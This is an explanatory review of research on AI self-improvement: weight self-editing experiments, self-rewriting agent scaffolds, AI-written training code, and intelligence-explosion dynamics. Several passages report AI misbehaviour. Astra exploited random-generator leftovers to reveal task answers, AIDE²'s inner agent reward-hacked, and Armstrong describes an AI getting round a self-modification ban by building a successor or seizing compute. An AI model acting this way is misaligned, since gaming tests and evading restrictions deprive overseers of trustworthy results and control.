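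One task was to change a network that recognizes 20 breeds of dog and cat so that it would treat pairs of similar breeds as one. Astra averaged the weights for the two breeds and failed on all ten networks. Suppose breed A has the weights (1, 0), breed B has (0, 1), and an unrelated breed C has (0.6, 0.6). A photograph of breed A might produce the features (4, 0), which give A a score of 4 and C a score of 2.4. The averaged weights, (0.5, 0.5), give the merged class a score of 2, so the network chooses C. Taking the larger of the two weights in each position gives (1, 1) and a score of 4. This rule worked on eight of the ten networks. Astra found it without further help after the researchers told it that the features are never negative, which it could have checked itself.

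Astra also found shortcuts in some of the tasks. In early versions, the researchers had used an ordinary random number generator to set a network's starting weights, and training had left some of those weights unchanged. In 15 cases Astra used the unchanged weights to work out the generator's starting point and regenerated the other starting weights, which revealed the answer in some tasks. The researchers rebuilt these tasks and did not count the results.

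Newer models may soon overcome these failures. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took 30 of the attempts on which Astra had done worst and gave them to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The first Astra had passed 13 of them, and the successor passed 29. Choosing attempts on which a model did badly would produce some of this gain by itself, but the successor passed 14 of the 15 attempts that depended on unseen photographs, while the first Astra had passed only 1. The trained networks in these tests had at most about 400,000 weights, roughly 1/2,000 as many as Qwen3.5-0.8B, itself a small language model.

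## Can a language model improve itself by editing its own weights?

In the MIT experiments, Astra edited other networks. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave language models their own weights and asked them to improve themselves. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the old claim about seed AI on a modern system. The best edit raised a model's accuracy on new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model found its edits mostly by trial and error, and they mainly helped it finish answers it used to leave unfinished.

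### What the models had to work with

Fan and colleagues used four models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. They told each model to get better at competition math by changing its weights. The model first answered 256 practice problems and could read all its graded answers. In each turn after that, it could run Python code on its weights, have its edited and unedited versions answer the same practice problems, or look up the activations that a text produced. It was allowed up to 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, where one "pass" could cover hundreds of answers. The software blocked gradients, so the model could not train itself.

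An edit affected only the copy that answered the problems. The model that thought about the edits kept its original weights throughout the session.

The instructions gave the model a good deal of help. They told it to study its wrong and unfinished answers first, look for an internal cause, and test changes at several strengths. They also supplied one function to find the direction between two groups of activations and another to weaken that direction in a matrix. Astra had used this kind of edit on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model did not have to invent the method, but it had to decide which answers to compare, which layers to edit, and how strongly to edit them.

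### From the last layers to layer 8

In its first session, the 27B model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. It solved 61.7% of the practice problems and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. In one unfinished answer, it found a result and then repeated the same four sentences, including "I will output the response", until it reached the limit. The model edited ten of its weight matrices to break such loops. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

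Tests with such long answers were slow, so the model had time for only a few. For the next session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens. The model now ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the problems, but 96% of its finished answers were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.

The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers, so it first edited layers 56 and 48 of its 64 layers. These edits mostly made it worse. In one test, the edit corrected one answer and spoiled six. After eight passes, the model guessed that its long-windedness might begin earlier in the network and tried editing layer 8, although the difference it had measured was smaller there.

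For its final edit, it averaged the activations at layer 8 over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. It then weakened the direction between the two averages by 5% in the two matrices that write to the residual stream at that layer. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on the 39 practice problems it used to test this edit. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the longer token limit, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

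### Eight more sessions

Fan and colleagues then improved the procedure. The model could now compare up to four edits in one pass. Before it decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested that edit once on 256 practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. They ran eight sessions this way:

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
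| 1 | Raise a "time-step bias" by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times the output along a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Speed up forgetting in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Slow down forgetting in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 could easily be luck, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are much too large to be luck. The five withdrawals also count in the model's favor, since an AI that edits itself has to recognize when an edit has failed.

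The eight sessions were separate attempts at the same task. Each started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed, so no session benefited from an earlier edit. Fan and colleagues describe the model as getting steadily better over the sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before it and scored higher. But there were only three submitted edits, and they would arrive in order of increasing quality one time in six by chance.

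### What the best edit changed

Of the model's 64 layers, 48 use linear attention. Such a layer keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory and gradually forgets what it has read. In simplified form, the fraction of a memory that survives each new token is

exp(−e^A · ln(1 + e^(x + b))),

where x depends on the token, and A and b are learned numbers. The time-step bias is b. When a memory fades slowly, raising b by 0.5 makes it fade about e^0.5, or 1.65, times as fast. A memory that would have faded by half after 100 tokens does so after about 61.

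Session 8 made this one change in all 48 layers. According to the model, faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. This explanation is plausible, but a better score does not prove it. The edit also required no knowledge of how the network does math.

Fan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model finished it. Dividing the share of correct answers by the share of finished ones therefore gives the accuracy of the finished answers:

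| Version | Ran out of tokens | Correct | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The last column hardly changes, so the gain came almost entirely from finishing more answers. The gain is still useful because the edited model gives more correct answers within the same limit, but it is weak evidence that a model can make itself better at math.

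### Repairing a damaged copy

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model and asked the model to repair it. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the normal weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5%. They told the model only that some values were corrupted.

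The model found that the copy's activations grew enormously from layer to layer, identified the earliest layers as the likely source, and tried several repairs that failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped every weight at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and 19 others, and the copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%.

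When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the matrix in layer 30, accuracy rose to 55.0%. The model had found the cause but wrongly treated the damage as widespread, and its 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. With only those 19 changes, the copy solved just one problem.

This is the best evidence in the study that a model can find a fault by reading weights. Even so, the repair didn't require knowing what the damaged rows had done. The new values were nothing like the originals and only had to be small. The repair worked for images too, although the model had tested it only on text. On six sets of image problems, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

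Fan and colleagues compare the repair to an injured animal's recovery, but the undamaged model did all the reasoning the repair required. The damaged copy could not solve a single math problem and could hardly have repaired itself. A seed AI that damaged its own reasoning with a bad edit would need a backup or outside help.

### How the smaller models failed

The three smaller models had the same tools. Ninety percent of the 2B model's code runs failed, and it made no edits. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

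The 4B model compared its edited and unedited versions in 17 tests. The edited version solved no problems in any test, while the unedited version solved 40% to 50%. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 blocks of weights, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its weights. It tested the results only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal any harm. The edit it submitted reduced its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero.

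None of the three repaired its damaged copy. The 9B model printed the spread of the weights in each matrix of its copy. The spread in the damaged matrix was about eight times as large as in any other, but the model's output didn't mention this.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to rewrite themselves as they get larger. They ran only one session of each kind at each of the smaller sizes, so the exact size at which this happens is uncertain. An even smaller model also did very well once other software took over judging its edits.

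### A small model and a strict judge

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The model chose from a list of 318 blocks of weights, saw some statistics and sample values, and proposed a simple change, such as multiplying some of the weights by 2. A separate program tested each change on two batches of practice questions and kept it only if the model gained enough correct answers overall and did no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposed the next change.

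Accuracy rose from 11.8% to as much as 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 7.0% to as much as 32.2% on MATH-500. One edited model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 although it differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

These were the best of many runs. For each dataset, Ling and colleagues also tested six runs that they had chosen in advance. Those runs gained an average of 24.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

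The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, usually because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the instructions. The judging program kept only 12% of the valid ones. In the most successful proposal, the model read that the average of some numbers was -1.979, then multiplied one set of weights by this figure and added it to another set. Its explanation was that somebody had multiplied the weights by this number by mistake and that the edit undid the error, but undoing it would have required dividing. Its entire explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence from its answer to a practice question.

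The order of the list strongly affected which layers were edited. When the list was in random order, 2.9% of valid edits were in the first layer. When Ling and colleagues sorted the list by layer, that share rose to 62%. The 15 best models from the sorted list all had changes to the numbers that control forgetting in the first layer, the A in the formula above. The edit with -1.979 lowered A, so that layer forgot about seven times more slowly, whereas the 27B model's best edit had made its layers forget faster. This difference is a reason not to put much trust in either model's explanation, though the results don't contradict each other, because the models and layers differ.

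Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. With the list in random order, the best result on GSM8K was 32.8% for random edits and 31.9% for the model's edits. On MATH-500, random edits achieved nothing with the same number of attempts, while the model reached 17.3%. Given about 70% more attempts, random edits reached 13.6%. The model's proposals were somewhat better than chance on the harder problems. Ling and colleagues did not test random edits with the sorted list, which produced the highest scores, so nobody knows how close random edits could have come to the 62.2%.

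Nearly every answer that an edit corrected was one the original model had not finished. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, found the same for Astra's edit of this model. Turning off the model's long reasoning before it answers, without changing any weights, raised its MATH-500 score from 7.6% to 48.6%, a gain 93% as large as the one they measured from Astra's edit. With long reasoning off, the unedited model also scores about 16 percentage points higher than the best self-edited model on MATH-500, but slightly lower on GSM8K, at 58.1%.

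Yang and colleagues also looked at the MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts. Of the edited model's correct answers to these problems, 97.7% were to problems the unedited model could also solve at least once in 32 tries with different settings, so the edit mainly made single answers more reliable.

### Four nights of self-editing

Two days after the first paper by Fan and colleagues, most of the same group published *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which edits could accumulate. Qwen3.5-27B did household tasks in a text-only house, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by typing one command at a time. Between working periods it had a "night" to study its record and edit its weights. Each night began with the weights left by the previous one.

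The agent could use up to 512 tokens per step, and on held-out tasks it ran out on 45.9% of steps before giving any command. These failures led to more failures, because the next prompt included the end of the unfinished reply. The agent used its record to identify the long replies as the problem.

The first night produced nothing. The researchers then required short tests to cover at least 64 tasks, which made small effects easier to see. On the second night, the agent found a direction in its last layer that separated short replies from overlong ones. Removing the direction from that layer had no effect, and neither did an edit to layer 48. The agent then tried layer 16, where its first edit seemed to make replies longer, so it reversed the edit. After comparing several strengths, it multiplied that layer's output along the direction by 11.

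This edit reduced the share of wasted steps on held-out tasks to 39.5% and raised the share of completed tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. The result is solid because it comes from thousands of episodes and the agent had measured almost the same reduction in waste on separate tasks that night.

The edited agent still wasted more than a third of its steps, but its attempts to improve itself further on the third and fourth nights failed. On the fourth night, one edit looked promising on practice tasks but not on tasks the agent had not used, and the agent withdrew it. Other edits have failed in the same way. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used practice problems to design an edit that would stop another model from looping. The edited model scored 4.8 percentage points lower on the test problems, although the drop could be due to chance.

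So the agent kept its one improvement but did not get better at finding the next. The researchers had also improved the agent's tests before the second night, which may explain part of that night's success.

### Five generations

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested more directly whether improvements build on each other. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B wrote eight candidate edits to its own weights. A program tested them on 500 math problems hidden from the model and kept the best edit if it helped. The edited model then wrote the next eight.

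The gains over five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points, for a total of 2.5. If each edit had made the model a better editor, we would expect the gains to grow, unless the remaining improvements became harder to find as quickly as the model got better at editing.

Some of the total also comes from choosing the best scores. If luck typically moves an edit's score by half a percentage point, the best of 40 edits that did nothing would appear to gain about 1.1 points. A fairer measure is accuracy on 500 other problems that were not used in the selection, which rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li report this figure only for the first and last models, so it does not show how much the later generations contributed.

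Ling and colleagues tested whether editing its own weights makes a model better at editing them. They compared a Qwen3.5-0.8B model that edited itself along the way with a setup in which the original model wrote all the edits. The two did about equally well on average. In longer runs on math problems, the edits that the program kept produced no further improvement on average.

### Understanding or search

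*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit may improve a benchmark score because someone found it by search rather than by understanding the network. Qwen3.5-0.8B was clearly searching, since its explanations were often nonsense and another program judged its edits.

The 27B model showed more understanding. It identified what was going wrong from its answers, chose sensible measurements and usually accepted its test results. Fan and colleagues conclude that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in the experiments they run around an edit, and less in the edit itself. But the model could not reliably predict from its weights what an edit would do. It started in the wrong layers and found layer 8 by guessing, and the household agent at first changed its weights in the wrong direction.

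Search works well here because many different edits can stop a model from rambling. Ling and colleagues tried 352 random edits on Qwen3.5-0.8B, one at a time. On GSM8K, 24 of them scored above the range of ordinary noise, though about 18 would have done so by chance even if none had worked. But the best edit was a real improvement and raised the test score to 22.3%, nearly twice the original. A model with 20 forward passes has a chance of finding such an edit by trial and error. If only one edit in a billion would fix a problem, the model would need a way to predict which edits might work.

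The experiments also don't show that a model has an advantage in editing its own weights. The 27B model learned about itself by running code, reading activations and comparing test scores, and another model could do this equally well. To detect an advantage, researchers would have to have a different model of equal ability edit the same weights with the same tools and see whether its edits were worse.

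## How do AI systems contribute to their own improvement without reading their weights?

AI systems now contribute to better AI mostly by working on the parts that people can read too: the scaffold around a model, its training data, its training code, and the daily work of a research laboratory. The weights are the least readable part of a model. Usually the AI proposes a change, and the change is kept if it passes a test. If the weights then change, they do so through ordinary training.

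### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) relied on tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs. They argued that nobody can prove in practice that a change will help an agent that runs on a language model. For instance, whether an extra tool for running tests helps depends on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

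Their first agent was a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agent solves programming tasks, and its scaffold is a Python program, so improving the scaffold is one more programming task. Each round goes as follows:

1. The software picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of test problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
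3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code.
4. The software tests the new agent on 10 problems, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it is among the best so far.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Agents with high scores and few descendants are the likeliest to be picked. In simplified form, an agent's chance is proportional to

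s / (1 + n),

where s is its score and n is the number of its direct descendants. An agent that scores 40% and has three descendants gets 0.4/4 = 0.1, while one that scores 20% and has none gets 0.2, so the software is twice as likely to pick the weaker one. This keeps unpromising agents in play, which turned out to matter. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had at first lowered the score.

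After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent in that run had scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used to choose it, so some of that score was luck, but most of the gain remained on the full set.

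The language model itself stayed the same throughout. The agent had given itself better tools and habits, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replacing one piece of text without rewriting the rest, and making several attempts and having a model choose between them. Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the original and improved scaffolds and tested them on SWE-bench:

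| Model inside the agent | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

In the original scaffold, the newer Claude did no better than the older one, so a poor scaffold can hide most of a model's ability. But the same improvement to the scaffold raised one model's score by 40 points and another's by 10. Someone who understood every line of the scaffold could not have predicted those gains from the code, because they depend on the weights.

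Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent got better at improving itself. In a comparison run, the original agent did all the rewriting, however good its descendants became. That run made progress early, then leveled off and ended below the full system. This is better evidence that improvements build on each other than the experiments on editing weights provide. It also fits the task they chose, because an agent that is better at fixing other people's programs should also be better at fixing its own.

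However, the agent could not access or change the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents, which people had written. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some other systems do let an agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one successor that judges agents by how well their descendants do, and another that rewrites its tools in the middle of a task. All of these systems still choose what to keep based on results.

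Some agents rewrite only their written instructions, not their code. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, criticize researchers for typically reporting such methods only on the single benchmark where they help. Zhang and colleagues did test their agents on a second benchmark. The agent that improved itself on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, but the one that improved itself on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

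### A model that writes its own lessons

A better scaffold helps a model use what it has already learned, but doesn't train it further. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes the data for its own further training. The model reads a passage and produces a "self-edit", which contains text to train on and sometimes the training settings. Ordinary gradient training then adjusts the weights.

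Suppose a passage says a bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work. The self-edit might include the sentence "Work on the bridge began in 1923", which follows from the passage but does not appear in it. After training on the self-edit, the model has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does well, the software rewards it for writing that self-edit, so over many passages it learns to write notes it learns more from.

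With this method, the share of correct answers rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. This could be because a model is best at teaching itself, or equally because SEAL had practiced this task with rewards and GPT-4.1 had not.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. SEAL's models could choose only the data and settings, while the procedure that updates the weights stayed fixed.

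SEAL therefore needs a model that understands the passage, which language models are good at, but the model doesn't need to know where or how its weights will store the facts. Similarly, a student can learn from exam results which revision notes work without knowing anything about the hippocampus.

### Faster training code

In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to improve programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores the first. The models suggest changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best correct ones go into a database that the models draw on for their next attempts.

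Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data center scheduling, circuit design, and matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, and that this cut total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup shortens the routine's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23), so the routine must have taken up about 5% of training time. Speeding up that routine could therefore never have shortened training by more than about 5%.

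This is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But a faster routine still calculates the same product, so the resulting model is cheaper to train but no smarter, unless the company spends the savings on more training. On Yudkowsky's scale of self-understanding, this is close to the first epoch, which includes compilers. Unlike a compiler, AlphaEvolve can find arrangements that nobody listed in advance.

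Language models have become much better at speeding up the code that trains AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each new Claude model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

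Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the program was to begin with, and that real training shouldn't be expected to show the same gain. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the same task. The results also show that Claude understands code well enough for many of its versions to be worth timing, whereas the older EURISKO's edits to long pieces of code almost never made sense.

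The evaluator's measurements, such as timing, also have to be right. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve the code for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The researchers ran AlphaEvolve briefly, found that other measures of quality lagged behind the score it was optimizing, worked out why, and then started a longer run. They recommend tracking several measures that AlphaEvolve is not optimizing. Lenat had a similar problem with the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

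### An agent that rewrites a researcher

AIDE, a research agent from the company Weco AI, builds machine-learning programs by writing many versions, testing them, and developing the promising ones further. In July 2026 Weco presented AIDE², in which an outer agent improves an inner research agent by rewriting its code. According to a profile of the company by AI Engineer, the outer loop selects improvements under a fixed budget for testing.

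AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that the outer agent took about 100 steps in eight days. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) says the result beat a version that human experts had hand-tuned for two years. Comparing eight days with two years makes the outer agent look somewhat better than it should, because it ignores how much work or computing each side used.

*Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reports that the inner agent's rate of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, fell from 63% to 34% over seven versions, although nobody had asked for that. A rate of 34% is still high for a researcher. The outer loop scored the inner agent on a measure that the inner agent could not see, so versions that relied on tricks that raised only the visible score lost out.

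AI Agent Store pointed out that Weco had released neither the code nor the data, so outsiders could not check any of this. AIDE² also falls short of the recursive self-improvement its admirers took it for. A better inner agent helps find the next improvement only if the outer agent also adopts its new methods.

### How much of the laboratories' work AI does

AI companies are the largest users of AI in AI research. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts the lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure cautious because the tracing has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

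In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says productivity almost certainly rose by less than that. One reason is that writing code is only part of the job. If coding used to take half of a project's time and is now ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it took before, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that eight times as much code would mean coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

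Claude often works on the code through a mixture of understanding and trial. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had to know which settings to suspect, but it found the cause, an obscure debugging option, by switching them on and off one at a time. It then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days.

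Claude agents have also carried out a research project on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

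Choosing what to work on remains harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude to suggest the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

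OpenAI has found much the same division of labor. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were doing more of every type of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

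OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its main figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Inference code is ordinary source code, so these failures show that code can be too hard for agents to work on even when they can read it.

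These figures measure activity, which can increase without speeding up progress, so METR tried to measure progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

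The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without AI's help.

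METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that readers cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. One bottleneck Anthropic mentions is that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

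### Whether the early writers were right

On one reading, Yudkowsky correctly expected that an AI could take over its makers' work on its own code. Claude now writes most of the new code at the company that builds it. It reads that code, changes it, and helps produce a successor that does the same work better. The Darwin Gödel Machine does on a small scale roughly what Yudkowsky described in 1999, including using its improved version to make the next improvement.

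The other reading is that an AI's abilities lie in its weights, not in the code that AI now works on. The best scaffold that Zhang and colleagues found would solve nothing if the model it runs had random weights. They acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can do, and propose that a later version rewrite its own training code to produce a better model. But an AI that did this would have to test the new model to find out what it can do, as developers do today.

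Both descriptions are accurate, but the original argument was about the advantage an AI would get from a special view of its own machinery, and none of these cases depends on one. Claude sees the same training code as Anthropic's engineers, and a rival's equally skilled model could improve it just as well. Claude's advantages over the engineers are speed, patience and the ability to work in many copies at once, none of which requires self-understanding.

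How far understanding can replace testing depends on what a change affects. When AlphaEvolve speeds up a matrix routine, the routine must still give the same product, and a good programmer can often see from the code why it does and why it is faster. But the value of a new scaffold tool, set of training notes or training method depends on what a network does with it. The AI may have good reasons to expect an improvement, as human researchers do, but it has to run the model or train a new one to find out.

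Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that the field has mostly advanced through people making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, AI can speed up much of AI research without anyone learning to read weights. Each attempt still takes computing power, which OpenAI expects to limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but they also had far more computing power than a year earlier.

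## What does opacity change about runaway self-improvement and stable goals?

Early writers thought an AI that could read its own design would improve itself very quickly, and Yudkowsky hoped it could check every change well enough to keep its goals intact. A neural network that cannot read its own weights might still improve quickly in other ways, but the hope for stable goals depends much more on being able to read them.

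### How experiments slow the loop

Yudkowsky's seed AI could find a better memory algorithm by studying its own code, and start using it right away. Developers of neural networks usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and a large training run can take months and cost a lot of money. In 2023 some people on LessWrong concluded that runaway self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky described was unlikely with neural networks.

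The toy equation for self-improvement shows what such a delay does. Knowledge K grows at the rate dK/dt = c·K, and if c = a·K, then K reaches infinity in a finite time. This assumes that every new discovery speeds up research at once. Suppose instead that the speed of research depends on the newest finished model, which reflects what researchers knew some time τ ago:

c = a·K(t − τ)

Now c always depends on a level of knowledge that researchers have already reached, so c is finite and K cannot become infinite by any particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks rapidly toward zero.

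Growth can still be extremely fast with a delay. If K starts at 1 and a is 1 per year, K becomes infinite after one year without a delay. With a one-year delay, K is about 2.7 after one year, 15 after two and 8,400 after three. A slow training run therefore prevents K from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows a runaway that would look much the same to anyone living through it.

Progress will be slow only if the gains themselves become harder to find. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that they will. He agrees that models now help to build better models, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the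 later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Similar models tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to give them useful work. A researcher may gain a lot from 3 or 4 agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest cannot, then the whole job gets faster by a factor of

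1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If p is 90%, 10 agents make the job 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, but even a million agents can't make it more than 10 times as fast. Lambert's last friction is that people decide who gets expensive computing power, and they are unlikely to give AI models billions of dollars' worth for unsupervised experiments.

The problem with single scores is worse because weights are unreadable, which Lambert does not mention. If an AI could see from the weights that a change would make a model better at programming but worse at writing, it could reject the change without testing it. Because it can't, it has to test every ability that matters, and may miss one.

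METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against progress following a perfectly straight line. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step because researchers were using AI to make all the easy improvements first. A single doubling of the pace fits his view and the start of a runaway equally well, and we could tell them apart only by seeing whether the pace keeps doubling.

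### Improving without reading oneself

A program can get the benefits of self-improvement without changing itself. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, made this point about safety measures that forbid an AI to edit itself in *Self-improvement without self-modification* (2015). He observed that such an AI could build a second AI and hand over its resources, or change the things around it instead of itself. An AI that can't read its weights is in much the same position as one forbidden to edit them, so it could use the same workarounds.

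*Intelligence explosion*, an encyclopedia entry, likewise treats an AI's work on its own software as only the most typical case of self-improvement. An AI could also seize computing power across the internet, or learn enough about proteins to build far better computers. Neither requires the AI to understand itself. But Armstrong's point is more about what is possible than how quickly it could happen. An AI that builds its successor by ordinary training still has to wait for the training to finish.

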